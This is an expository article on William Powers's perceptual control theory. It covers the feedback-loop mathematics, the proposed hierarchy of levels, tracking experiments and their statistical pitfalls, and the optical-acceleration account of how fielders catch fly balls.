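# Perceptual control theory: goal pursuit through layered negative feedback

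## How the theory explains purposeful behaviour

William T. Powers, a medical physicist and independent scholar of psychology, developed perceptual control theory (PCT) from the 1950s until his death in 2013. The theory holds that people and animals act to keep their perceptions near levels they set themselves, called reference values. A driver turns the wheel to keep the lane looking a certain way through the windscreen. A cat moves nearer the stove until it feels warm enough. Powers claimed that in such cases the person or animal keeps something it senses steady by varying its movements as needed. He extended the idea to ambitions and moral principles by proposing layers of control, each of which sets the reference values for the layer below.

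PCT explains purposeful behaviour through the negative feedback loop, a circuit in which the difference between a sensed value and a desired value drives action that reduces the difference. A thermostat is the usual example. Bodies uncontroversially contain such loops, but PCT proposes that purposeful behaviour in general consists of them. This is a bold proposal because much of that behaviour seems to need something more.

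Purposeful behaviour is usually explained by search, which means generating candidate actions or plans, evaluating them, and choosing the best. A chess program searches when it tries out thousands of continuations before it moves. Planning is working out a course of action before carrying it out, typically by search. It normally relies on a world model, an internal representation from which a system can predict the results of its actions. Feedback control involves no search, planning or world model. A thermostat turns the boiler on when it detects that the room is too cold, without comparing alternatives or predicting what the boiler will do to the room.

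How much flexible goal pursuit can layered feedback loops produce without search, and when do they need a planner? This question applies to a fielder running to catch a ball, a student with an exam in June, and some trained neural networks.

### Origins

Powers built on the work of two founders of cybernetics, the post-war study of control and communication in animals and machines. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had applied feedback engineering to living things in *Cybernetics* (1948). The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had asked in *Design for a Brain* (1952) how a system could keep its vital variables within safe limits by changing its own organization. After about six years of work, Powers and two colleagues, R. K. Clark and R. L. McFarland, published a two-part paper in 1960, *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior*, which Powers (1989) reprinted in *Living Control Systems*. Powers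 gave the fullest statement of the theory in his book *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973).

Psychologists did not take up perceptual control theory. In a 2005 preface, Powers recalled that he had expected them either to know its ideas already or to welcome them, but that by 1973 they regarded feedback as a fashion of the 1950s. The blog Slate Star Codex, in its *Book Review* of the 1973 volume, estimates that a handful of people still work in his tradition. *Neurodynamical Computing at the Information Boundaries of Intelligent Systems* attributes the neglect to the rise of mainstream cybernetics, which overshadowed Powers's version of biological control, and reports some renewed interest. Researchers still use the theory, for example in *Living Control Systems*, a 2025 study of honey bees that shares its main title with Powers's collection.

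### Once round the loop

For example, a driver may want to hold a car at 10 metres per second on a hilly road. The car's speed is the controlled variable, the aspect of the world that the loop keeps stable. This description of the loop's parts follows *The Study of Living Control Systems*, a textbook by Marken, one of Powers's long-standing collaborators.

An input function (the driver's eyes and brain) turns the car's speed into a perceptual signal, p. A comparator subtracts p from the reference value, r, and the difference is the error. An output function converts the error into action, o, which here is the push of the engine. The loop's gain, G, is the amount of output it produces per unit of error. The output affects the speed through the physics of the car and the road. So do disturbances, d, which are all the influences on the speed other than the driver's action, such as slopes, wind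 or a full boot. The resulting speed feeds back into the input function, closing the loop. The feedback is negative because an error produces output that reduces the error.

If we choose units so that all the conversion factors equal one, two equations describe the whole arrangement:

o = G(r − p)

p = o + d

The first describes the driver and the second the road. Both hold at the same moment, so we have to solve them together. Putting the first into the second gives p = G(r − p) + d. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + G) = Gr + d, and therefore

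p = (Gr + d)/(1 + G)

Suppose the gain G is 100 and the reference speed r is 10. On a downhill stretch that adds 5 to the speed (d = 5), the perceived speed is 1005/101, or 9.95, and the engine supplies the remaining 4.95. When the road turns uphill and subtracts 5 (d = −5), the perceived speed drops to 995/101, or 9.85, and the engine's output rises to 14.85. The disturbance has changed by 10 units, but the speed has changed by only about 0.1. If the engine's output had stayed fixed, the speed would have dropped by the full 10.

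Nothing in this loop detects the hill. Even if the driver couldn't perceive slopes and knew nothing about gravity, the engine would still push harder by almost exactly the right amount. In this sense, feedback needs no world model, which explains most of the theory's appeal.

Solving for the output o gives G(r − d)/(1 + G), which is close to r − d for any large gain G, so the output barely depends on the gain. Someone who plotted the driver's action against the slope would get a very regular line and might mistake it for a law about drivers, but its shape comes almost entirely from the physics of the car. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, called this a behavioural illusion. He illustrated it with a bird whose eyes do not move in its head and whose head turns to follow a bug. When the head tracks the bug well, the bug's image stays almost still on the retina,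 so the supposed stimulus hardly changes. The precision of the tracking comes from the geometry, though an observer might attribute it to a precisely calibrated chain from retina to neck.

The equations leave out time, but real loops have delays, which can make a high-gain loop unstable. Suppose the driver's output starts at zero on the downhill stretch and each step of the loop waits for the one before. The speed is 5, the error is 5, and the output jumps to 500. The speed is now 505, the error −495, and the next output −49,500. Powers showed that the loop can be stabilised by letting the output move only a fraction K of the way towards its newly computed value at each step. Every step then multiplies the remaining distance from the steady state by 1 − K(1 + G), so the loop settles only if K is below 2/(1 + G). For a gain of 100, that limit is 2/101, or about 0.02. If K is exactly 1/101,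 the loop reaches the steady state in one step. If K is between 1/101 and 2/101, the output overshoots and oscillates before settling, and if K is above 2/101, the swings grow.

A strong loop must therefore respond slowly relative to its delay. Slowing the loop does not reduce its final accuracy, because it settles at the same values as before, 9.95 and 9.85. However, it cannot counteract disturbances that change faster than it can respond.

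### Why perception, and what a goal is

To control something is to hold it steady against disturbances. A control system does this to its perceptual signal, and its output is the one thing in the loop that has to be free to vary. In the worked example, the perceptual signal moved by 0.1 over the hill, while the output moved by 9.9. Engineers commonly say that a control system controls its output, which Powers thought was the most damaging mistake in the field.

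*Allostatic Self-efficacy*, a paper on fatigue and depression, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. An organism has access to its blood sugar or its distance from a cliff only through its senses, so it can control these quantities only by keeping the sensory input at the desired level. The difference between controlling a quantity and controlling the sensory input usually matters only when the sensor is wrong. If the speedometer reads 2 too high, a driver who relies on it will hold the reading near 10 and the car near 8 without noticing the error.

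Powers gave two reasons why people came to describe control systems as controlling their output rather than their perception. Engineers shield a sensor from everything except the effect their customer cares about, which makes the useful result look like a controlled output. He also blamed a diagram in Wiener's book, where life scientists mistook the reference signal for a stimulus because it was drawn as an arrow marked "input" entering from the left. A customer can set a thermostat's reference signal with a dial, but an animal's arises inside it, where no one else can reach it. A helmsman, for example, can decide to keep the compass several degrees off the intended course to allow for magnetic variation, and an observer who assumes the reading should match the course will mistake this for an error.

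The internal reference also resolves an old puzzle about purpose. Marken illustrates it with William James's 1890 comparison of Romeo with iron filings. Filings move towards a magnet as Romeo moves towards Juliet, but a card placed in the way stops the filings, while Romeo finds another route. For the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed", and the path can change without limit. But the end lies in the future, and a future event cannot cause a present one, so behaviourists, who explained actions as responses to stimuli, had reason to be suspicious of purpose as an explanation.

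In a control loop, present signals cause an action, rather than the future state it aims at. The reference is a physical signal that exists before the action, and the difference between it and the current perception drives the muscles. This happens whether or not the perception ever comes to match the reference. If it never does, the difference keeps driving action for as long as the reference lasts.

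Romeo's wall is harder to explain than this suggests. Marken counts the wall among the disturbances that Romeo's actions oppose. But a loop that only reduced his distance from Juliet would keep him pressed against the wall, because walking round to the gate would first take him further from her and increase the error. A single loop can explain persistence and varying effort, but not detours, which PCT attributes to the layering of loops.

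### Loops that set the goals of other loops

In a 1973 *Science* article, also in his collection, Powers asks the reader to picture a soldier standing at attention. A sideways force of one kilogram should swing the soldier's arm out by 30 degrees, but the arm moves by only one degree because some loop is holding it in place. If the soldier is then ordered to point at a passing helicopter, his arm sweeps slowly across the sky, yet it resists a brief shove as stiffly as before. The loop that holds the arm's position is still working, which raises the question of why it doesn't resist the sweep.

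When a person points at a moving helicopter, the arm sweeps because the loop that controls its position receives a changing reference value. A second loop perceives the angle between the arm and the line of sight to the helicopter, and outputs a stream of new reference values for arm position. Throughout the control hierarchy, the output of a higher loop sets the reference values of lower ones.

The equations of the single loop show why a higher system has to act by setting the reference of a lower one. If a higher centre tried to move the arm by adding 10 units of force directly, the force would act as a disturbance to the lower loop, which with a gain of 100 would cancel all but 10/101, or about 0.1. If the centre instead raised the reference by 10, the perception would rise by about 9.9. Powers, Clark and McFarland recognised in 1960 that systems with their outputs tied together work against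 each other, which leaves the reference as the only workable place to intervene. In Powers's account, moving up a level explains why someone is doing something (he raises his arm in order to point), and moving down explains how.

Many psychologists think that action is hierarchical. *The Take Control Course*, a paper on a form of group therapy, identifies the distinctive part of PCT as the rule that higher layers act through lower ones. A commenter on a LessWrong summary of Powers's book *Behavior* contrasts this with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's well-known subsumption architecture, in which a higher layer suspends a lower one and takes over the legs. In PCT, a loop for avoiding obstacles only has to send a direction to the layer below, and needs no information about whether the robot has legs or wheels.

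The 1960 paper describes demonstrations that need only two people. In the first, one person holds out an arm and the other gives the hand a sudden push down. The arm springs back, and recordings of muscle activity show an active correction. Next, the first person agrees to swing the arm down as soon as the push comes. The arm still springs up before going down, because the fast loop finishes its correction before the slower one has changed its reference. In a third version, the person must swing the arm sideways and touch the partner's fingertip, which shifts by four or five inches at the moment of the push. The hand moves quickly to where the fingertip was, then makes a slower correction. Finally, the person follows a fingertip round a circle at about one turn a second. When the fingertip stops suddenly, the follower carries on for nearly half a second.

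The first three are good evidence for quick loops working inside slower ones. The last is more ambiguous. Powers and his colleagues attribute the overrun to a slow loop that perceives and controls sequences, but one would also expect it from someone predicting where the finger would go next.

### The eleven levels

Powers proposed that the layers correspond to kinds of perception, each built from the ones below it. His final list had eleven kinds. The table lists them from the top down, using the example of someone making tea for a visitor.

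| Level | What the tea-maker keeps near its reference |
|---|---|
| 11. System concept | Being a hospitable sort of household |
| 10. Principle | Guests come first |
| 9. Program | Making tea, with its choice points: if the kettle is empty, fill it; if the guest takes milk, fetch some |
| 8. Sequence | Leaves, then water, then milk |
| 7. Category | Something that counts as a cup (a mug will do) |
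| 6. Relationship | Spout above cup |
| 5. Event | One complete pour |
| 4. Transition | The speed at which the kettle tips |
| 3. Configuration | The bend of the arm and the grip on the handle |
| 2. Sensation | The felt effort of holding the kettle up |
| 1. Intensity | The tension in a single muscle |

If the kettle is heavier than expected, the lowest levels compensate without involving the plan for the visit. If there is no milk, the program has a branch for that, or a higher-level principle selects another program. The scheme handles many surprises this way, each at the lowest level that can deal with it.

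The number of levels has changed over time. The 1960 paper had six and called its account of the sixth "still rather vague". The 1973 book had nine. Later, in the journal *Closed Loop*, Powers said of his eleven, "I suspect they are too few", and explained that no general principle generates the list. He and Clark had found their levels by examining examples of their own experience. That is a reasonable way to form hypotheses, but it gives no particular reason to expect a brain to be organized in eleven layers.

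The loops at the top of the stack have no higher loops to set their references, so those references must come from somewhere else. In 1960 Powers and his colleagues attributed them to noise or to random changes in the system. By the time of the *Science* article, Powers proposed that the highest goals serve certain inherited quantities that the body must keep within limits to survive, and he declined to restrict these to food and water. Reorganization, his proposed learning process, links the highest goals to these quantities. When a vital variable strays from its inherited reference, the loops themselves begin to change at random. The changes slow down as the error shrinks, so arrangements that reduce it tend to persist.

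### Where planning might fit

PCT accounts for thinking ahead through what Powers, Clark and McFarland called an imagination connection. Normally, a higher loop sends a reference to lower loops and receives a perception of what they have achieved. When the imagination connection is switched on, the higher loop receives its own reference back as though it were that perception. It then proceeds as if the lower loops had succeeded, so the person can run through an action without moving. Their example is a golfer who thinks of using his putter like a billiard cue. He imagines the shot, realises that it would clash with his idea of what golf is, and decides against it.

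The imagination connection supplies one part of search, evaluating a candidate before acting on it, but very little of a world model. The short circuit returns the specified result, so every imagined putt goes where the golfer intends, whereas a planner needs to find out which putts would miss. The connection also doesn't explain where the candidates come from.

The ninth level, the program level, raises a similar difficulty. Powers took his examples of problem-solving programs from Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, the pioneers of artificial intelligence. He described such programs as fixed lists of instructions with choice points, in which every possible path is settled once the program is written. But those programs searched for solutions by generating possible steps and testing them. If the program level includes this kind of search, then PCT has given search a place in the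 brain without replacing it, and the interesting question is how rarely the lower levels need it.

Rival theories put prediction much lower in the hierarchy. Active inference, for instance, treats action as a way of making the brain's predictions about its own sensations come true. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) quotes the observation that active inference includes an anticipatory part in its control of action, which PCT does not. A plain feedback loop responds only after an error occurs. This hardly matters when the loop is quick and errors do little harm, as with a speed error of a tenth of a metre per second on a hill, but it would matter a good deal at the edge of a cliff.

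### How much of the hierarchy anyone has built

Researchers have working models of the lower levels, covering muscle tension, limb position and target tracking. Physiological evidence also supports the lowest levels, most clearly in the spinal reflexes. The support weakens quickly at higher levels, as Powers acknowledged. He wrote in 1973 that from the fourth level on, brain experiments gave less help and he relied more on finding plausible definitions. He also took a good deal on trust at the lower levels. Powers and his coauthors wrote in 1960 that "we would give up right here" if they had to design a many-layered system that would not oscillate or lock up. They assumed stability because people are generally stable. Nobody has built a working model of all eleven levels, and principles and system concepts have only been described.

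Powers's test for the controlled variable involves gently disturbing a quantity to see whether the person's actions cancel the effect. The Slate Star Codex *Book Review* imagines trying this on Lenin by hiding his pen and paper. If he was controlling for communism, he should make up the loss with some other communist activity. If he doesn't, a defender of the theory can say that he was controlling for social status all along. The reviewer concludes that claims about the upper levels are unfalsifiable.

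That seems slightly too strong, because an experimenter who names the variable beforehand and says how to measure it can turn out to be wrong. But nobody has a measure of how much communism a person perceives, and without one neither the test nor a simulation can begin. So no single level on Powers's list neatly separates the modelled levels from the conjectural ones. A relationship, such as a cursor being on a target, is at level six, above sequences of movement, but it is no harder to program than they are because its perceptual function is a subtraction.

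## Keeping a cursor on a target

That subtraction is the core of the theory's standard experiment, the tracking task. A person sits at a screen for a minute or so and moves a handle, joystick or mouse to keep a cursor level with a target. In one version the target stays still while a computer moves the cursor with a smooth random disturbance. In another the target moves, and some experiments combine the two. When there is a disturbance, the cursor's position is the sum of the disturbance and the handle's position, and the person sees only the total, not how much of the cursor's movement came from their own hand.

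Powers published the first PCT tracking experiments in 1978, and tracking has supplied most of the theory's quantitative evidence since. The experimenter knows the disturbance exactly, can record every movement, and can run a simulated person on the same task with the same disturbance.

### The simulated tracker

The simulation in Bourbon and Powers (1993), in *Models and their worlds*, takes four lines. If c is the cursor's position, h the handle's, t the target's and d the disturbance, the program repeats these steps:

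c = h + d

p = c − t

e = r − p

new h = h + k × e × Δt

The first three lines work as they did for the car on the hill, except that p is now the gap between cursor and target, and r is the gap the person wants, usually about zero. In the last line, the error sets the handle's speed through the gain k. The time between steps, Δt, is a thirtieth of a second here.

For Bourbon and Powers's participant, the best-fitting k was 8.64 per second. If the target is still, the reference is zero and the cursor is 10 units too low, the handle starts moving at 86 units per second and covers 2.9 units before the next step. The gap shrinks to 7.1, then 5.1, then 3.6, and after a third of a second it is about 0.3. If the disturbance changes in the meantime, the next step starts from whatever the gap is then.

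People can't react to what they saw a thirtieth of a second ago. In *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity*, Parker, Tyson and colleagues (2017) therefore used a model that responds to the error from a short time earlier. They also added damping, which pulls the handle back towards its centre so that output does not build up. Their model has four parameters to adjust for each person: gain, delay, damping and reference.

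### How closely it fits

Parker, Willett and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic evaluation of the evidence for perceptual control theory*, found 13 studies that had simulated tracking with a PCT model, with 53 participants in total. The figures are in an earlier version of the review, a chapter of Parker's (2018) doctoral thesis, *An investigation of the proof-of-concept for a perceptual control approach*. Six studies reported correlations of .961 to .999 between the simulated and the real movements. Four reported average errors of about 1 to 10 per cent of the target's or disturbance's full movement.

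These numbers make the model look more accurate than it is. A practised person keeps the cursor on the target, so any model that does the same will resemble the person. A constant offset between the two doesn't change the correlation, and a short lag barely lowers it. Most of the studies reported the fit to the same runs used to tune the model, and in several the author was the only participant.

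The 2017 experiment avoided most of these problems. Twenty volunteers each did 45 one-minute runs with an irregularly moving target, and the researchers tuned a model to each person's first 15. A week later, the models' cursors differed from the real ones by an average of 1.82 per cent of the target's range. However, the researchers had chosen a difficulty at which each person could stay within 3 per cent of the target, so a model that just copied the target would have had an error of about 3 per cent. The control models did better than that, but by less than one might expect from a correlation of .99.

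Models tuned to other people did almost as well, with an error of 1.91 per cent. The parameters differed reliably from person to person, the gain most of all, and stayed fairly stable over the week. But most of the fit comes from the loop and the task, which are the same for everyone.

### What the correlations hide

When someone is good at holding the cursor on a still target, the handle mirrors the disturbance, as the engine's output mirrored the slope. In two experiments that Parker reviews, the correlation between handle and disturbance was about −.98, although the participants could not see the disturbance. The handle's correlation with the cursor, which they watched throughout, was between 0 and .1. These figures make it look as if people respond to the invisible disturbance and ignore the cursor, which is Powers's behavioural illusion again.

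In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) reproduced the pattern in a simulated loop with no delay and a fixed reference. Output correlated −0.999 with the disturbance, although the disturbance affects the output only through the perception. The perception correlated 0.002 with the output and 0.043 with the disturbance, the latter too low to distinguish from chance.

The correlation is near zero because the last line of the program makes the error set the handle's speed rather than its position. The error is therefore largest when the handle is moving fastest and zero when the handle pauses at either end of its travel. Over a whole run, each handle position occurs about as often with a positive error as with a negative one, so their contributions to the correlation cancel out. Kennaway proves more generally that a smoothly varying quantity that stays within bounds has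 zero correlation, in the long run, with its own rate of change.

So a low correlation between perception and action is not in itself a sign of good control. Kennaway found it even when the disturbance changed too fast for the loop to counteract. Some loops don't show it. If output is proportional to error, as in the equations for the car on the hill, and the reference stays fixed, output and perception correlate perfectly. In practice, noise can hide this correlation too, because a good controller leaves so little variation in its perception. When Kennaway treated a tenth of the disturbance's variance as unmeasured, the correlation fell from exactly 1 to 0.13.

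Kennaway criticises a set of methods for inferring causes from observational data. They assume faithfulness, roughly that two variables are uncorrelated only where the causal diagram requires it. Control systems can violate this assumption because they oppose disturbances, which makes effects along different routes cancel. The assumption is usually defended on the grounds that a cause could go unnoticed only if its effects cancelled exactly, which would be a freak coincidence. In a control system, the cancellation results from how the system works, and neither more data nor a small change in the gain removes the problem. Kennaway examined several attempts to extend the methods to systems with feedback and found that each relied on a condition that excludes control systems.

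The argument against inferring causes from correlations when a controller may be present is convincing, but the causes can still be found. Kennaway allows that very frequent measurements can reveal a link that disappears in sparser ones, and Bourbon and Powers recovered a gain from ordinary tracking records because they already assumed a control loop. The other way to find the causes is to intervene.

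### Testing for the controlled variable

It is surprisingly hard to see what someone is controlling. Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, asked people to judge what a person was trying to do in a tracking task with two rubber bands knotted together. The person was controlling the position of the knot, and most of the observers got it wrong. Powers's test for the controlled variable replaces the guess with a procedure:

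1. Name a variable that the person might be controlling, and decide how to measure it.
2. Apply a disturbance that should change the variable, and work out how much it would change if nobody resisted. The disturbance has to be small and slow enough for the person to handle.
3. If the variable changes about as much as predicted, reject it. If it changes much less, look for the action that is cancelling the disturbance.
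4. Think of other variables that the same action would have kept steady, and find a disturbance that affects one but not another.

The third step reverses ordinary experimental logic, because the evidence for control is the absence of an expected effect. It can also mislead observers. In Kennaway's example, a candle placed near a thermostat cools the rest of the room because the furnace runs less. An observer might look for a candle detector in the furnace, but the thermostat senses only its own temperature.

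In an experiment by Marken that Parker describes, six people used two game paddles to move two cursors while a third moved by itself. Separate random disturbances pushed all three. The candidates for the controlled variable were the positions of the two cursors and the distances between the three. Marken scored each candidate on a scale where values near zero mean it varied about as much as it would have uncontrolled, and larger negative values mean someone was holding it steady. The positions scored about −1 and the distances about −11. Marken had told the participants to keep the distances constant, so the experiment mainly checks that the test gives the right answer when we already know it.

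A later experiment by Marken tested whether people in ordinary tracking control the vertical distance between cursor and target or the angle of an imaginary line between the two. Moving the cursor and target further apart sideways doesn't change the vertical distance, but it reduces the angle that a given vertical gap produces. Someone who controls the angle should therefore correct less vigorously and track less well. Participants did track less well, as did the model that controlled angle, while the distance model's performance didn't decline. The angle model also fitted participants' movements more closely, especially at the widest separations, which suggests that they weren't just worse at judging distance across a wide gap.

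If Marken is right, the standard model used the wrong variable for decades and still fit people's behavior very well. At a fixed sideways separation, small angles and small distances rise and fall together, so a model using either one will fit. A close fit can therefore be evidence for a control loop without showing which variable the loop controls.

In Marken's online demonstration *Nature of Control*, a person can decide to hold the cursor about 100 pixels from the target, like the helmsman who keeps the compass off the intended course. The measured tracking error is then large, but the cursor's stability shows that control is good.

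### Three models and a hidden disturbance

Bourbon and Powers compared the control model with two rivals. In their stimulus-response model, the handle's position is a fixed function of the target's, which for their participant was 0.89 times the target's position minus 0.8. Their planned-output model, which they call "cognitive", learns the target's pattern during practice and then reproduces the movements from memory. They generously assume it learns the pattern perfectly.

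One person practised with a target that rose and fell steadily, taking 2.8 seconds each way. The researchers fitted all three models to the last minute of practice. Without refitting them, they then used each model to predict a single unpractised minute in two new conditions. In one, the target's speed varied unpredictably from sweep to sweep. In the other, a hidden disturbance also pushed the cursor.

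The stimulus-response model should still follow the erratic target, but it should fail with the disturbance, which doesn't change anything the model responds to. The planned-output model should fail in both conditions. The control model should succeed in both, because it acts on the gap between cursor and target, whatever the cause. The table gives the correlation between each model's handle movements and the person's.

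| Condition | Stimulus-response | Planned output | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady target (practised) | .977 | .977 | .989 |
| Erratic target | .989 | .230 | .981 |
| Erratic target and hidden disturbance | .296 | .119 | .996 |

The results rule out every model except the control model, which does best in the hardest condition. This is impressive for a four-line program with two adjustable numbers, even with only one participant.

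The losing models are very pure versions of their theories, though, because neither uses the cursor. Bourbon and Powers reply that a model repaired to respond to the gap between cursor and target, or to keep comparing its plan with what is happening, is a control system. That is fair, but it also counts PCT's most interesting rivals as versions of PCT. Parker points out that most current theories of movement combine feedback with prediction, and that no one had properly compared PCT's tracking model with one of these.

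Marken and Powers made their own model fail by reversing the connection between handle and cursor partway through a run, with no visible sign of the change. Each correction then made the error worse, and both the person's cursor and the model's ran away from the target. The person recovered after about 0.4 seconds, but the model did not. In a 1995 posting reprinted with *Models and their worlds*, Powers recalled that they added a second level, which reversed the first level's action when it detected a runaway, and that the model then matched people again. This is a good example of what a layer can add, although they designed it after seeing the failure.

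### Targets that people can anticipate

Regular targets are a more serious problem. If the target moves at a constant speed v, the handle must also move at v to keep up. The last line of the program moves it at that speed only when k × e equals v. The cursor therefore trails the target by a distance of v/k, which is a delay of 1/k at any speed. With k at 8.64, the delay is 0.12 seconds.

A higher gain would shorten the lag, but delay limits the gain, as it did for the car. For a loop like this, Kennaway puts the limit on k at roughly one divided by the delay. So the lag can't be much shorter than the delay, which is at least about 100 milliseconds for a hand responding to a visual change.

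People do better than this. In *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control*, Parker, Weightman and colleagues (2020) analysed how 28 people tracked two kinds of target. The average lag was 221 milliseconds when the target moved irregularly, but only 54 when it followed a sine wave, a smooth, regular rise and fall. A plain loop would need a k of about 18.5 to lag by 54 milliseconds, and at that k a delay of 100 milliseconds would make it oscillate out of control. Some earlier experiments found no lag at all on regular targets. Bourbon and Powers's model matched their participant on the steady target partly because it contained no delay.

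The common explanation is that the brain builds an internal model of the target's motion and uses it to send commands early. The psychologist E. C. Poulton distinguished two kinds of anticipation in 1952. Course anticipation uses the longer pattern of the target's motion, such as when it will turn. Speed anticipation uses only the target's current speed.

Speed anticipation is easy to add to a loop. The perceptual function adds a little of the target's velocity to the target's position, so the loop aims slightly ahead. Aiming 1/k seconds ahead removes the lag on a steadily moving target. Parker and colleagues fitted the loop to their data with and without this anticipation. For the sine wave, the version with anticipation was significantly more accurate at assumed delays above 170 milliseconds, and it matched people's timing better at delays of 85 milliseconds or more. In a sample recording,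 the cursor falls behind while the target speeds up and gets ahead while it slows down, as expected if the person is extrapolating the target's current speed.

But the same change gave no advantage on irregular targets, even though their velocity was just as visible. The researchers suggest that people may not extrapolate when they can't tell which way the target will go next. If so, some process must detect that a target is regular before extrapolation begins, and the fitted loop doesn't include one.

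The broader reply within PCT is that a higher loop does this. In Martin Taylor's 1995 model, target velocity changes the reference of the position loop. By extension, a still higher loop could perceive the rhythm and size of the target's swings, keep the person's movements in step with them, and pass a moving reference down. Parker suggests finding the level responsible by abruptly disturbing the target's timing or speed and measuring how long people take to correct, since higher levels should take longer.

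That reply explains the missing lag without a planner, but it still relies on prediction, because aiming ahead assumes that the target will keep going. A loop that controls a pattern must contain something that determines the next part of the pattern, which amounts to a small world model. People do seem to have one. They can keep following a regular target for a while after it disappears from view, though their timing gets worse and their movements get smaller. They also track a repeated stretch of an irregular path better than a new one, even when they haven't noticed the repetition. Extrapolating the target's current speed doesn't explain either result. The imagination connection might account for tracking a hidden target, but at the time of Parker's thesis nobody had tested it in a tracking model. None of this requires search, since the person doesn't have to compare alternative movements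 before making one.

### From tracking to other behaviour

Bourbon and Powers argue that a theory that fails in the simplest case has no chance in harder ones. This argument counts against pure stimulus-response and pure planning accounts, at least where unpredictable disturbances matter. It gives much less support to the claim that a theory that succeeds in the simplest case will also succeed in harder ones. Tracking provides everything a control model needs: one continuous variable, immediate feedback and a reference that the experimenter more or less dictates. None of the reviewed studies modelled reorganization, which is how perceptual control theory explains learning.

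When the experimenter doesn't dictate the reference, a close fit can mean very little. In a 1989 experiment that Parker describes, Powers let a participant freely vary the cursor's position relative to the target. He worked out from the recorded movements what the reference must have been at each moment, put those values into the model, and obtained a correlation of .998. The high correlation was almost guaranteed, because the reference came from the movements it was supposed to explain. The exercise shows that a loop with a changing goal could have produced the behaviour, but it doesn't explain why the goal changed.

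A tracking model may not fit some behaviour at all. A 1993 exchange between Hans Blom and Powers in *Closed Loop* includes the objection that a high jumper cares about the greatest height of the jump, not about holding to a path on the way up. For a rocket flying to Mars at full power the whole way, the only decision is when to turn round. There is no error to reduce from moment to moment, and finding the right moment to turn usually takes trial and error.

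## Catching a ball and guarding food

A baseball outfielder has to reach the landing point of a fly ball by the time it comes down, often only three or four seconds after it leaves the bat. In 1968 Seville Chapman showed in the *American Journal of Physics* that a fielder could do this by adjusting his running from moment to moment, without predicting the landing point from the start of the flight or working it out later.

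### How a fielder can arrive without predicting

Suppose the ball comes straight towards the fielder and there is no air resistance. If the flight lasts T seconds, the ball's height after t seconds is (g/2)t(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the ball's horizontal speed is v, its horizontal distance from the landing point is v(T − t). Someone standing at the landing point looks up at the ball at an elevation angle α, and the tangent of that angle is the height divided by the distance:

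tan α = (g/2)t(T − t) / (v(T − t)) = gt/(2v)

The T − t cancels, so the tangent rises at a constant rate for the whole flight.

Fielders standing elsewhere see a different pattern. The table gives the tangent for three fielders who stand still while a ball flies for 4 seconds at a horizontal speed of 15 metres per second, taking g as 10 metres per second squared.

| Seconds after the hit | 10 m too near the bat | At the landing point | 10 m too far back |
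|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

If a fielder stands too close, the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rises faster and faster until the ball passes overhead. If he stands too far back, the tangent rises more and more slowly, then falls as the ball drops in front of him. McLeod and Dienes (1996) state Chapman's result exactly: the acceleration of the tangent is zero if and only if the fielder is standing where the ball will land.

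So the fielder should run back if the tangent is speeding up and forward if it is slowing down. In PCT terms, his perceptual signal is the tangent's acceleration, usually called optical acceleration, and its reference value is zero.

The rule works because the fielder's horizontal distance from the ball equals the ball's height divided by the tangent. If he keeps the tangent rising steadily, it is still well above zero when the ball's height reaches zero, so the distance must also be zero, and he and the ball arrive together. The fielder who starts 10 metres too far back would jog forward at a steady 2.5 metres per second, without knowing T, v, g or the landing point.

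McLeod and Dienes questioned the relevance of Chapman's analysis to real balls, which meet air resistance. *Paradoxical popups* (2008) notes that Chapman wrongly thought the effects of air were negligible. With drag, the tangent no longer rises quite steadily for someone at the landing point. But the argument about height and distance holds for a ball on any path, as long as the fielder can run fast enough to keep the tangent rising steadily. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) cite evidence that fielders cancel optical acceleration even for pop-ups, high balls whose paths can differ greatly from a parabola.

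A fielder can't tell from the rule whether he can run fast enough to reach the ball. In *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) examined whether optical acceleration, combined with a fielder's top speed and acceleration, could also explain how people judge whether a ball is catchable. They concluded that people judge this some other way.

Under Chapman's rule, the fielder responds to an error in optical acceleration, which is available early in the flight and depends on where the ball will come down. Although a miss is final, the error appears well before the catch is lost, so the fielder can act in time without a forecast.

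### Which variable the fielder controls

Chapman's rule deals with running forwards and backwards. For balls hit to one side, researchers have added a second rule, such as keeping the ball's bearing constant. In 1995, McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser proposed a single variable that covers sideways running as well. They suggested that the fielder runs so that the ball's image climbs in a straight line, called a linear optical trajectory.

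Marken proposes instead that the fielder controls optical velocity, the speed of the ball's image. This is hard to distinguish from cancelling optical acceleration, because an image moving at constant velocity has no acceleration. The two differ after a target lurches. If its image then moves steadily at twice the old speed, a loop that controls acceleration no longer has an error, but a loop that controls velocity keeps correcting until the old speed returns.

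Researchers also dispute whether people can see optical acceleration well enough to use Chapman's rule. Brouwer, Brenner and Smeets (2002) argued from laboratory measurements of observers' sensitivity that fielders don't use it. Zaal, Bongers and colleagues (2012) replied in *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* that such measurements don't so easily support conclusions about natural behaviour.

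The theories predict similar running paths for ordinary fly balls, so Fink, Foo and Warren used virtual balls. According to Brown Alumni Magazine's *How to Catch a Fly Ball* (2010), players wore head-mounted displays and ran freely in a space 40 feet square while the researchers recorded their head and glove positions. Some balls followed physically impossible paths. A fielder who relied on an early prediction should have run to the wrong place, but the players kept adjusting, moving forwards or backwards in the way that cancels optical acceleration. The results also counted against the linear optical trajectory theory. Warren told Brown University (2010) that the results contradicted popular models in which people carry the world's physical laws in their heads.

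In *Chasin' choppers*, Shaffer, Marken and colleagues (2013) had people chase toy helicopters, whose erratic flight makes the candidate variables easier to tell apart. They tracked pursuer and helicopter continuously and compared the recorded movements with those of simulated pursuers. The optical-acceleration model failed. The optical-velocity model best matched where people ran, but a model based on short straight segments best matched the path of the helicopter's image.

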